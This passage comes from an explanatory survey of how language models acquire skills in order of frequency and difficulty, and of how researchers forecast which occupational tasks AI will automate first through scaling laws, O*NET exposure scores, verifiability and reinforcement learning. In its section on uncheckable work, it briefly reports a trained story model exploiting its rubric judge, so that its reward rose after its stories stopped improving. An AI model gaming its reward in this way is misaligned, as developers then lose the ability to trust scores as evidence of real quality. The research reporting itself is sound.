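In Huang and colleagues' rule, the tasks share no features, so learning one never makes another easier, although in real text it often does. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* includes this effect by measuring complexity relative to what a network already knows, but Minniti and colleagues did not test the idea on natural language. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studied language models and found that they learned simple skills before the more complex skills built from them, in much the same order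 from model to model. The researchers also predicted how performance on combined tasks would develop over training, without testing the models on those tasks along the way. Averaged over the tasks, the predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model.

A skill's own frequency can therefore be a misleading guide to when a model learns it. A model may learn a rare skill early if it has already learned most of what the skill requires from other text, as with the Catalan facts, and may learn a common skill late if one necessary part is rare. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to predict a token at about the time it learns the last pattern that the token depends on.

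A model can also get some answers right before it has the skill. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studied models that had to compare two entities. Early in training, their answers depended on which name appeared more often in the text. The correct method, which uses the values being compared, came later, and only if examples of the task made up more than a critical share of the training data. The early shortcut appeared at every share tested (0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent). A model using this shortcut would therefore score well on a test in which the more common name is usually the right answer.

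### What scaling exponents can show

Even where frequency determines the order in which skills are learned, it may be a poor guide to how long each one takes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network on two independent parity puzzles, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer puzzle took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long expected if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. Most of the progress on it came after the network had finished learning the common one.

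They traced this to the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. Plain gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so a rare skill always gets small steps. Some other optimizers adjust for the size of the gradient. The most extreme use only its sign and change every parameter by the same amount. While the network is learning the common skill, that skill determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has mastered it, the rare skill determines the signs and gets steps that are just as large. Adam, a widely used optimizer, falls between plain gradient descent and using only signs. In a simplified model that uses only signs, the network still learns skills that differ greatly in frequency in order, from most to least common, but each takes about the same time.

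The quantization model predicts a smaller scaling exponent for data than for parameters, whereas the equal-time account predicts that the two are equal. The usual figures, from DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model, are about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given that parameter exponent, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25, which is fairly close. But when Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the original data in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), they got about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. These figures are closer to the equal-time account, since the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.26. However, when *Physics of Skill Learning* repeated the 500-puzzle parity experiment with different settings for Adam, the best-performing settings gave exponents between the two predictions.

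Scaling exponents are also a poor way to check whether a model has learned everything it should have by a given point. In the 2026 essay that Xu and colleagues built on, Michaud points out that pretraining could miss skills without this affecting the exponent. The loss formula shows why. Suppose that a network works its way down the list to skill $n$ but misses a fraction $m$ of the skills at every frequency. Its loss is then

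$$L_n = c + (b-c)\Big[\,m + (1-m)\sum_{k>n} p_k\Big]$$

The missed skills add a constant to the loss, and the rest of the loss still falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. In the earlier example with $\alpha = 0.5$, the share of tokens whose skill is missing fell from 7.6 percent at the hundredth skill on the list to 2.4 percent at the thousandth. If the network misses a fifth of all skills, that share falls only from about 26 to 22 percent. After subtracting the constant 20 percent, the remainder falls to 0.32 of its earlier value, the same ratio as in the earlier example.

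Researchers who fit a scaling law have to estimate its constant term from the same curve, and they usually interpret it as the part of text that no model could predict. They would therefore mistake missed skills for randomness in language. A smooth scaling curve doesn't guarantee that a model has learned all the common skills. Developers may be able to add some of the missing ones later through reinforcement learning.

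### Sudden or gradual learning

The quantization model assumes that a network either has a skill or lacks it. This seemed to fit reports of emergent abilities, which small models lack and which appear, often abruptly, in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per token this rises to 35 percent, and at 99 percent to 90 percent. As accuracy per token improves steadily, the score stays low and then rises sharply.

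"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, occurred under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. When models' arithmetic answers were rescored with a measure that gave partial credit, the sudden jumps in their scores largely disappeared.

Michaud defends sudden learning against this criticism. Many sudden gains can add up to a smooth average, so a smooth score on a whole test does not show whether the individual gains were sudden. The loss on single tokens is better evidence because it changes continuously with the model's predictions and has no pass mark that could create an artificial jump. In Wang and colleagues' token curves, the loss stays flat, falls, then flattens again, which supports Michaud on this point. They found the same pattern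 when they varied the amount of data or the size of the model instead of following one run.

But a fall that looks short on the scale of a whole training run may still be gradual. Wang and colleagues chose the S-shaped curve because it is simple and easy to interpret, and they do not claim that it is exact. Predicting one token may also involve several skills. Whether the cause is a new skill or a strict scoring rule, a model's score on a particular test can stay near zero and then rise quickly, which makes forecasting difficult.

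In the same 2026 essay, Michaud concedes that no clean experiment could falsify the quantization hypothesis. If a model improves gradually, defenders can say it is learning many small skills, and if it learns a skill out of the expected order, they can cite the skill's complexity or prerequisites. These explanations are hard to rule out without an independent way to list the skills in advance. Narrower claims can be falsified, and one that has held up so far is that models learn the same task sooner when it appears more often in their training text.

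## From an order of skills to an order of work tasks

In the quantization model, how often a skill is used determines how large a training run must be before a network learns it. But a work task such as answering a customer's complaint draws on several skills at once, so a forecast about work needs a rule that turns the order in which networks learn skills into an order of tasks.

### A rule for whole tasks

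The simplest rule is that an AI system can do a task once it has learned the rarest skill the task needs. This bridging rule is an assumption, and it does not follow from the quantization model. It treats a task as impossible while any skill is missing and as possible as soon as the last one arrives. If a network needs $\tau$ relevant tokens to learn a skill, and the task needs a set $S$ of skills with use frequencies $p_k$, the data required is

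$$D_{\text{task}} = \frac{\tau}{\min_{k\in S} p_k}$$

Suppose that $\tau$ is 1,000. Task A needs three skills that each come up once in a billion tokens, so a network can do it after training on a trillion tokens. Task B needs two skills that come up once in 10 million tokens and a third that comes up once in 100 billion. On average, B's skills are about 67 times as common as A's, yet a network needs 100 trillion tokens to learn B, 100 times as many as for A. Task B might be a town clerk's reply to a letter about a bylaw that only this town has, which takes two common skills, writing letters and explaining regulations, and rare knowledge of the bylaw.

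On the same figures, AI would augment task B long before task A, although it would automate A long before B. The network learns B's two common skills after 10 billion tokens, and from then on it could draft the letter while the clerk supplies the bylaw. It cannot help with A until a trillion tokens, when it can do the whole task.

Tasks that need many skills also tend to be automated late. Suppose a model has nine in ten of the skills that jobs require, and tasks draw on these skills at random. It could then do 73 percent of the tasks that need three skills, but only 12 percent of those that need 20. This is one possible reason for the measured effect of task duration, which a later section covers.

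The rule can be too strict, because a model that can search the town's records only needs to have learned how to find and apply the bylaw, not the bylaw itself. It can also be too lenient, because a model may have every skill and still fail to combine them. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review of research on knowledge that is rare in training data, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe models that mishandle text mixing two languages. They attribute this to the rarity of the combination, since the models have learned the parts. Models also did worse on messages in Indian languages typed in Latin letters, even when they seemed to have identified what the user wanted. A forecaster could count each combination as a further skill with its own frequency, but this would make the list of skills much longer and the forecast harder to test.

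### Text about work and the work itself

O*NET rates how often workers perform a task, but these ratings are not a reliable substitute for the use frequencies of real skills, which are still unknown, because people write a great deal about some kinds of work and almost nothing about others. Programmers debug code every day and leave a public record of it in forums and code repositories. Data entry keyers store completed documents, but hardly anyone writes about that task. Bookkeepers put most of their work in writing, but in private files that AI developers cannot easily obtain.

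Counting how often text mentions a task would not measure how often the task's skill helps to predict text either, because a sentence can name a task without containing a single token that the skill helps to predict. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) describes a system that uses a small language model to pick out sentences in job ads that describe a task, then matches them by meaning to O*NET's task statements. Its evaluation covered 2.05 million such sentences, so matching large amounts of text to O*NET is practical. But an ad for someone to reconcile monthly bank statements teaches a model how to write ads. A model would learn reconciliation mainly from worked accounts, where predicting the next figure depends on the calculation.

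Nobody appears to have published even a rough count of how often O*NET tasks appear in a pretraining corpus. The nearest substitute is *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025), in which three language models scored about 19,000 O*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on each of four properties. One property was data abundance, meaning how many digital examples of the task exist. The instructions gave debugging software as an example of a 2, working out business requirements with software architects as a 1, and adjusting industrial machinery by feel and sound as a 0.

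These scores are only the models' estimates of how much data exists. A three-point scale is far too coarse for the bridging rule, under which a single skill makes tasks A and B differ by a factor of 100. The question covered the whole task, so the common parts of a task like B could earn it a high score. The models may also have relied on superficial cues. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated almost any job with "technician" in its title as much more exposed than the other two did.

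Records of what people ask chatbots to do are another possible substitute, but *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), which builds tests from O*NET's work activities, finds that no kind of current usage data covers the full range of US work. Forecasts based on these records would also be circular, because people mostly bring chatbots tasks that chatbots can already help with.

### Know-how that nobody writes down

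Some skills are rare in text because the people who have them seldom describe them. Badhe and colleagues give diagnostic workflows, legal procedures and technical practices as examples of sparsely documented knowledge. They report that models do well on common medical conditions, but in one study open models missed about 60 percent of the rare diseases in patient records, even when the prompt listed the relevant signs. Models that do well on bar exam questions often invent answers about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. Under the bridging rule, a lawyer's filing in a county court would not be automated until models learned that county's rules, however well they knew contract law.

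Economists call know-how that people find hard to put into words tacit knowledge. Schaal scored it too, giving 2 to tasks that need little of it, such as entering data from paper forms, and 0 to tasks that need years of experience, such as checking whether an event venue meets a customer's needs. Occupations with abundant digital examples tended to need more tacit knowledge, and so did better-paid ones. Much professional work would therefore come early in the order of automation if ranked by data abundance, but late if ranked by tacit knowledge. Schaal gives all four properties equal weight, so these two scores partly cancel out. Under the bridging rule, a task's place in the order would instead depend on its scarcest ingredient, which for many professional tasks may be the judgment that experienced people rarely write down.

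A model might learn some of this judgment indirectly. For example, a finished audit shows which items the auditor chose to question, even if it doesn't explain why. But such records contain less information than an explanation would, and it is unclear how many a network would need.

Physical work leaves even less text. In Schaal's data, occupations with more routine manual work scored lower on data abundance, after controlling for several older measures of automation. The lowest-scoring occupations on all four properties combined included riggers, power-line installers and quarry rock splitters. Written instructions for splitting rock contain little about how hard to strike or how the stone feels when it is about to split.

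### Adding the missing data

Developers can also change how often a skill appears in their training data. Schaal notes that they increasingly train reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on high-quality data from people. In the example above, only ten of the dataset's trillion tokens exercise B's rarest skill. To raise that number to 1,000, the developer could collect another 99 trillion tokens of ordinary text or add 990 tokens about the bylaw, which would fit on two pages.

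The real threshold is unknown and may be much higher than 1,000. The added text may also have to be spread through training, since Huang and colleagues found that models learned less from widely spaced bursts of examples. Even so, targeted data would be far cheaper than 100 times as much text. A developer who bought such data for every skill that customers would pay for could reverse much of the original order. Frequency would still matter for skills that are not worth the expense and for missing skills that nobody has noticed. There could be many of these unnoticed skills, because a developer has to know why a model fails at a task before buying the right data.

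### Partial tests

Natural languages offer a rough test of frequency ordering, because the same request can be written in languages with very different amounts of training text. Badhe and colleagues report that performance falls sharply in languages with little training data, with severe drops in Amharic and Sepedi. Frequency ordering predicts this, but the languages also differ in how their text is split into tokens. Developers design tokenizers mainly around English, so words in other languages are broken into many small pieces, and the complex word forms of languages such as Amharic make this worse.

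Dialects of English avoid some of these problems. Models often fail at reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they solve in standardized English. The reasoning is the same, so the failure must come from the less common wording or from combining that wording with the reasoning. This fits the bridging rule, under which one rare requirement is enough to block a task. But transfer from English can weaken the link between data volume and performance, as with the Catalan facts.

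Programming languages would be a cleaner test in some ways, because researchers can set the same problem in a common language and a rare one and check the answers by running the code. They would still have to separate the effect of data volume from the help a model gets from similar languages.

Another approach is to hold the amount of text constant and change its content. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports on a model with 3.36 billion parameters, trained separately on 60 billion tokens from each of several collections of web text. For each collection, it measures how far the word frequencies were from those in a test, with a lower number meaning a closer match. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the results were:

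| Training text | Word-frequency mismatch (bits) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 73.65 |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 70.20 |
| C4 | 11.65 | 60.77 |

The closer the match, the higher the score. Missing words can't explain this, because each collection contained more than 99.9 percent of the test's vocabulary. But the differences in score aren't proportional to the differences in match. DCLM and C4 differ by only 0.1 bits in match but by more than nine points in score, while FineWeb-Edu and DCLM differ by about 0.35 bits and less than four points. The collections also differ in quality, because their makers filtered the web in different ways, and three collections are too few to separate the effect of quality from that of word frequency. The test also consists of school science questions, which are very different from work tasks.

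### Models that order tasks by computation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, forecast automation without using skill frequencies. They order tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet takes very little computation, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot, although people find it effortless. Korinek and Suh's tasks are much smaller than O*NET's. Teaching economic theory is one task in O*NET, but they would divide it into recalling theories, preparing slides, answering questions, grading problem sets and reading the expressions on students' faces.

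In Korinek and Suh's model, capital can do any task below a complexity threshold that rises exponentially. They assume both the threshold's growth rate and the distribution of tasks by complexity. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, the distribution has a long tail, so about 1 percent of the remaining tasks become automatable each year. The simulation starts with 61 percent of tasks automated, and the share would reach only about 68 percent after 20 years. In two other scenarios, task complexity has an upper limit, which the threshold passes after 20 years in one and after 5 in the other.

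Korinek and Suh took their 20-year and 5-year timelines from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in 2023 that AGI might arrive within that range. The dates are therefore inputs, and the model works out what they would mean for output and wages. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) restates the scenarios and explains that they differ mainly in the assumed distribution of task complexity. A fourth scenario combines rapid early automation, perhaps of cognitive work, with a long tail of harder tasks. In it, wages collapse and then begin to recover around the ninth year, once firms have built up enough capital to make labor scarce again.

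Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy, also places tasks on a single scale of complexity, but what matters most is the computation used to train the AI system. It counts better algorithms as extra computation. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at a starting value $f_0$ until training computation $C$ comes within $\Delta$ powers of ten of $T$, the amount needed to automate everything. After that, it rises in proportion to the logarithm of $C$:

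$$f(C) = f_0 + (1-f_0)\,\frac{\log_{10} C - \log_{10} T + \Delta}{\Delta}$$

If AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start and $\Delta$ is 5, each tenfold increase in computation adds 18 percent of all tasks. If $T$ is ten times higher than assumed, each step needs ten times as much computation.

*GATE* takes $T$, $\Delta$ and $f_0$ as given. Epoch AI chose $f_0$ so that the model reproduces the current share of world output that goes to computing. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Epoch AI set $T$ using the method of an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, which starts from the computation it would take to train a human brain. Users can change all three values.

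*GATE* also allows a system to do tasks beyond its training by using more computation while it works. At the default settings, using 100 times as much makes up for a tenfold shortfall in training, and extra computation can make up for a shortfall of at most about 300-fold. The quantization model has no equivalent, because running a network for longer does not give it a skill it lacks.

When it released the model, Epoch AI reported that even under conservative assumptions, the world would have enough computation to automate most tasks within two decades. That result assumes that every task becomes automatable with enough computation and that AI without a body can replace people in all of them. At the default settings, AI spending in the model also immediately reaches 20 percent of world output, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that the results depend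 on the assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

In *GATE*, complexity fixes the order in which tasks are automated, and economic incentives can change only the timing. Neither *GATE* nor the model of Korinek and Suh assigns real occupational tasks to positions on its scale, so a forecaster cannot use either to predict whether AI will do bookkeeping before legal research. *GATE* also leaves out the supply of data and the difference between manual and cognitive work. Epoch AI acknowledges that omitting data could make its timelines too optimistic, especially for tasks that require physical experiments.

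Skill frequencies could in principle supply the missing positions. With the parameter exponent of 0.08 that Michaud and colleagues measured, B's rarest skill is about 71 times as far down the list as A's, so learning it takes 71 times as many parameters as well as 100 times as much data. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so learning that skill takes about 7,100 times the computation. If each tenfold increase in computation automated another 18 percent of tasks, more than two thirds of all tasks would lie between A and B. This calculation would work for real tasks only if someone could measure the frequencies of their rarest skills.

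Ordering tasks by skill frequency and ordering them by computation often give the same answer. Both put much physical work late, because it leaves little text and takes a lot of computation, so the slow automation of physical work is not evidence for one ordering over the other. The two orderings differ on the clerk's letter. Applying a bylaw takes little computation, so Korinek and Suh's ordering would put it early, while frequency ordering would put it late. Summarizing a very long contract uses common skills but takes a lot of computation, so frequency ordering would put it early and Korinek and Suh's would put it late.

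### What would refute the forecast

A fair test of whether skill frequency predicts the order in which models learn work tasks would have to fix its predictions in advance, because complexity or prerequisites can explain away almost any order afterwards. Researchers could take open models with public training text, list the skills that a set of work tasks requires, and estimate how often the text calls for each skill. They could then publish the predicted order and test models of increasing size before reinforcement learning changes what those models can do.

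A few tasks automated out of order would not refute the claim, since frequency did not fully determine the learning order even on Minniti and colleagues' simple puzzles. The claim would fail if, among tasks of similar complexity, those requiring the rarest skills were automated no later than the others. The comparison has to account for complexity because Huang and colleagues showed that it also affects the order.

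If the predicted order failed, the bridging rule could be wrong instead, so the researchers would also have to test each skill separately. They could use Huang and colleagues' method of planting puzzles in the training text to plant a three-step procedure, keeping two steps common and varying how often the third appears. If models mastered the whole procedure only when they had seen enough of the third step, the bridging rule would hold. If success instead followed the average frequency of the three steps, the rule would be wrong even if models learned individual skills in order of frequency.

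The order in which firms automate tasks cannot settle whether frequency ordering is true, because costs and the links between tasks also affect what firms do. But the forecast would fail if fully trained models became able to do tasks in an order unrelated to how common the skills were in text. Frequency ordering would then be useless for forecasting which work tasks AI automates first, even if it might still be true of pretraining.

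## Reinforcement learning and tasks whose results can be checked

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks that developers choose. To teach bookkeeping this way, a developer could write a program that generates thousands of artificial ledgers and bank statements, hides errors in them, and checks whether the model finds each one. The model would get enough practice even if nobody had ever published a worked set of accounts. Learning such a task this way depends on whether software can simulate it and check the result, so reinforcement learning may teach tasks in a different order than training on text would.

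### The verifier's law

The best-known form of this argument is in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei. Checking a sudoku solution takes far less time than solving the puzzle, while checking the claims in an essay can take longer than writing them. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

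Wei breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, check results correlate closely with the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed. When a task has all five, a developer can make many training updates, each with a lot of information about what worked.

Preparation can make a task easier to check. A competition math problem is trivial to check with an answer key, and code is much easier to check with a good set of tests. An accounts office that had kept years of corrected invoices could use them as an answer key for invoice entry.

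As evidence, Wei points out that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. That leaves few such benchmarks for comparison, so the record doesn't show that AI learned checkable tasks faster than others.

### What reward adds to pretraining

In the 2026 essay on the quantization hypothesis, Michaud guesses that larger pretraining runs add rare skills, while reinforcement learning adds skills that are hard to learn but widely used. Under the learning-time rule of Minniti and colleagues, a skill can come late because it is rare or because it is hard. Noticing one's own mistake and starting again might be one of the hard skills. It is useful in both accounting and law, but published text mostly shows the finished work. If Michaud is right, each hard skill that reinforcement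 learning adds would bring many work tasks closer to automation at once.

Reinforcement learning may still need some exposure to a task in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems. The problems shared the same logic but had different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In pretraining, the models saw problems of every length in one setting, but only the simplest ones, with two operations, in a second. Reinforcement learning then covered both settings equally. The models failed to transfer what they knew to the second setting when it made up none or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, but succeeded when it made up 1 percent, even on problems with 20 operations.

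A minimum frequency in text therefore seems necessary before reinforcement learning can build complicated procedures out of simple ones. The minimum for real models is unknown. One percent is far higher than the frequency of skills that come up once in a billion tokens, but these models had only 100 million parameters, and a larger one might need much less.

Zhang and colleagues also found that rewarding models on problems they had already mastered made a correct first attempt more likely but did not increase the number of problems they could solve in 128 attempts. Rewarding them on slightly harder problems did increase that number. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for more realistic work. In models working through a computer's command line, reinforcement learning largely kept the existing low-level skills and changed how the models combined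 them. An 8-billion-parameter model that skipped a stage of imitating worked examples did worst. Knowing when to use which skill is arguably hard and widely useful, as Michaud's guess requires. Reinforcement learning of this kind would not supply the town clerk's missing bylaw, but it might teach a model to look it up.

### The RL Feasibility Index

In May 2026, Philip Moreira Tomei and Bouke Klein Teeselink used the verifiability argument to rank occupations. Their RL Feasibility Index rates how easy it would be to build a reinforcement learning environment for each of 17,951 O\*NET tasks, whether or not current models can do them. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, score the tasks using instructions they had developed with reinforcement learning experts.

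The model first decided whether a task required substantial physical interaction with the world. If it did, the task scored zero, because these training environments exist in software. This gate gave a zero to 40.7 percent of the tasks. The model then rated each of the other 10,640 from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, with 10 the most favorable for training:

| Dimension | What earns a 10 | Average score |
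|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result with certainty | 4.5 |
| Simulation | The setting is digital and very cheap to copy | 5.4 |
| Observability | All relevant information is in digital form | 5.5 |
| Variability | Every instance has the same structure | 3.7 |
| Decision depth | One input leads to one output | 4.4 |
| Feedback | Signals are immediate and specific to each step | 4.6 |
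| Tool access | The work runs through text, code or machine interfaces | 6.1 |
| Output | The product is self-contained and gradable by itself | 6.4 |

A task's index is the average of its eight scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

$$F_i = \frac{100}{9}\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{d=1}^{8} s_{id} - 1\right)$$

Here $s_{id}$ is the score of task $i$ on dimension $d$. The tasks that passed the gate averaged 45.5. The ratings also depended on the occupation. "Prepare reports" scored high for a statistical assistant, who mostly formats tables of numbers, and low for a chief sustainability officer, who must weigh qualitative evidence and the views of interested parties.

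An occupation's index is the average over its tasks, weighted by O\*NET's importance ratings. The weighted and unweighted versions correlate at 0.999, so the weights hardly matter. Across 894 occupations, the average index was 26.9 and the highest was 71. Fully digital clerical jobs such as data entry and payroll were the most exposed, while physical trades such as stonemasonry and floor laying were protected, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence is changing...and so are assumptions about its impact on jobs* (2026), a summary from Klein Teeselink's university. Exposure peaked among mid-career workers with upper-middle wages.

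Averaging the dimensions fits poorly with the verifier's law. A task that scored 1 on verification and 10 on everything else would get an index of 87.5, although nobody could reliably tell the model whether it had succeeded. Such cases are probably rare, because the eight scores tend to rise and fall together, and a single common factor accounts for 65 percent of their variation. This may be because feasibility really is one property, or because Gemini, which gave all eight scores in one response, formed an overall impression of each task and based every score on it.

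Tomei and Klein Teeselink checked the ratings against confirmed deployments. These can reveal scores that are too low, but they are less useful for finding scores that are too high, because a task may lack a deployment only because nobody has tried to automate it. They have yet to compare the ratings with those of human experts. That comparison matters because Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated technicians' jobs as far more exposed than two other models did in Schaal's study.

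### Plant operators and chief executives

The index correlates at 0.88 with the best-known exposure score, by Eloundou and colleagues, which rates whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink dropped the tasks that failed the physical gate, the correlation fell to 0.15. The two measures agree on which jobs software can't do, but their rankings of digital work are almost unrelated.

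Gas plant operators, railroad conductors, yardmasters and supervisors of aircraft cargo handling score high on the index and low on language-model exposure. They write little, but they choose among a limited set of actions, and instruments soon show whether a choice worked. Chief executives, musicians and microbiologists score low on the index and high on language-model exposure. A language model can draft and summarize for them, but much of their work has no objective measure of success, and feedback may take years. Skill frequency would probably also predict late automation for plant operators, since control-room decisions leave little public text, so their jobs are a useful test of whether reinforcement learning has changed the order in which work is automated.

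Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, collected about 888,000 files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which people had written instructions for AI agents to do particular tasks. They measured how similar in meaning these files were to O\*NET's tasks and averaged the results by occupation. The resulting ranking of occupations correlated at 0.56 with the RL Feasibility Index, 0.47 with a version of Eloundou and colleagues' score, and 0.26 with a measure of how much people use Claude for each occupation's work.

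The index therefore most closely matched what people build agents to do. Much of the match may again come from physical work, because oral surgeons, roofers and tire builders were near the bottom of the agent ranking. Lee and colleagues also describe the people who share these files as mostly technically sophisticated early adopters, and computer programmers ranked first.

### Job openings

Tomei and Klein Teeselink also looked for an effect on hiring by following job openings in 867 occupations over 51 months. They compared how openings changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in occupations with higher and lower scores. They let each broad occupational group follow its own path over time, so a slump in all office work, for example, would not count as an effect of the index. An occupation one standard deviation higher on the index, about 15 points, had 2.9 percent fewer openings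 after the release than it otherwise would have had.

The p-value was 0.085, so if the index had no relation to openings, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this large about one time in twelve. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 percent fewer openings to slightly more. King's College London reports the decline without mentioning this uncertainty.

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which made large-scale training on checkable problems famous, came out in late 2024 and early 2025. A fall in openings that began earlier, with ChatGPT, would more naturally reflect what language models could already do. The calculation also did not include a separate measure of exposure to language models, which is so closely related to the index across occupations that either could explain the fall. The estimate is weak evidence that AI affected hiring, and even weaker evidence that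 reinforcement learning was the cause.

### Work that no program can check

Under a strict version of the verifier's law, AI would make little progress on work such as advice or fiction, where no program can check the result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods, puts the vast majority of real-world tasks in this group. Developers increasingly train on them with rubrics, which split quality into criteria. For a hospital discharge note, these might include whether it lists every medication and tells the patient when to seek help. Another language model scores each criterion, and the training program combines the scores into one reward. The instructions for the RL Feasibility Index already assumed such methods and five more years of progress on them, so the index is a forecast under a loose reading of "verifiable".

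In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) relied on the fact that judging a story is easier than writing one, even for the same model. When a model picked the best of several of its own stories, its choice was better than its typical story, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and the size of the model. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on short fiction. A frozen copy of the original model compared its stories in pairs, one criterion at a time, and each story's reward depended on how many comparisons it won. Every 100 steps they added a criterion and gave it half the weight.

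Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5 percent of the time, and a similar method raised scores on a test of health conversations by 14.6 percent. With a fixed rubric, the reward kept rising after the stories stopped improving, because the model had learned to exploit the judge. The stories were compared with a small model's earlier work, not with a professional's. Motwani and colleagues say that the gap between open-ended and checkable work has widened as reinforcement learning has scaled up.

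Papers disagree about how good the judge has to be. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards. But in the preliminary experiments of *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), rubrics from a relatively weak model could not match rewards from running tests on code. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) rejects language models as judges of fiction because they cannot reliably tell good writing from bad. These findings may be compatible, because random errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, while a model can learn to exploit a consistent bias.

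Models have also improved at work that experts must grade by hand. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) tested models on producing documents, spreadsheets and similar work from 44 occupations and found that performance was improving roughly linearly over time. According to Epoch AI, an expert grades each task by comparing a model's product with a human professional's without knowing which is which. No program can check most of this work, so the gains are evidence against the strict version of the law. They don't show whether the improvement came from pretraining, from rubrics, or from skills that models first learned on checkable problems.

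Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favors the last explanation. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that models already generalize substantially from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't, though he cited no figures. He still had doubts about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Patel objected that stressing verification at all suggests the models do not really generalize. A commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, takes a middle position. It argues that models do somewhat worse on tasks outside their training, but that more work can be verified than it seems when its parts are considered separately.

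Checking also costs money after training. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person verify the result, and argues that cheaper computation lowers the first while scarce expert time limits how far the second can fall. Checking is hardest when results take a long time to appear. A model might draft a retirement plan in a minute, but an adviser would still have to review it line by line, and the client might not learn for 20 years whether it was sound.

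## How exposure measures score occupational tasks

Forecasters have lacked counts of how common each task's skills are in training data, so they have judged what machines can do by comparing lists of occupations or tasks with some description of the technology. The description might be an expert's opinion, a set of patents, test results or a paragraph about what a chatbot can do. The highest-scoring work is presumably automated first, so each measure implies an order of automation, even when its makers don't intend it as a forecast.

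### Rating whole occupations

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, started with whole occupations. With machine-learning researchers, they read O\*NET's descriptions of 70 occupations and labeled an occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks and 0 if not. They chose the 70 they felt most confident about and needed an indirect method for the other 632.

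In "The Future of Employment", Frey and Osborne argued that machines still lacked the ability to perceive and handle irregular objects, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They used nine O\*NET variables to measure how much an occupation depends on these abilities. The variables were finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces for perception and handling; originality and fine arts for creative intelligence; and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others for social intelligence. O\*NET rates most of these by level. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly into crates is medium and open-heart surgery is high.

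A classifier, which is a program that learns to predict labels from examples, then estimated how the 70 labels depended on the nine variables. It gave each of the 702 occupations a number $f$, which a standard formula turns into a probability that the occupation can be automated:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

An $f$ of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and an $f$ of 2 gives 88 percent. Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labels and predicting the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labeled automatable and one labeled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89 percent of the time. The labels therefore depend on the nine variables in a consistent way. The test can't show that the labels were right, because the same people provided both the training labels and the labels used to check the predictions.

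Frey and Osborne found that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7, which they called high risk, while 19 percent was in the middle and 33 percent was below 0.3. Occupations with higher wages and education levels had lower probabilities. They predicted two waves of automation. Transport, office support and factory work would go first, along with many jobs in services, sales and construction. Automation would then slow while engineers improved machines' perception and dexterity, and maintenance and repair work would follow gradually. Management, teaching, health care, science and the arts would come last, once machines had creative and social intelligence.

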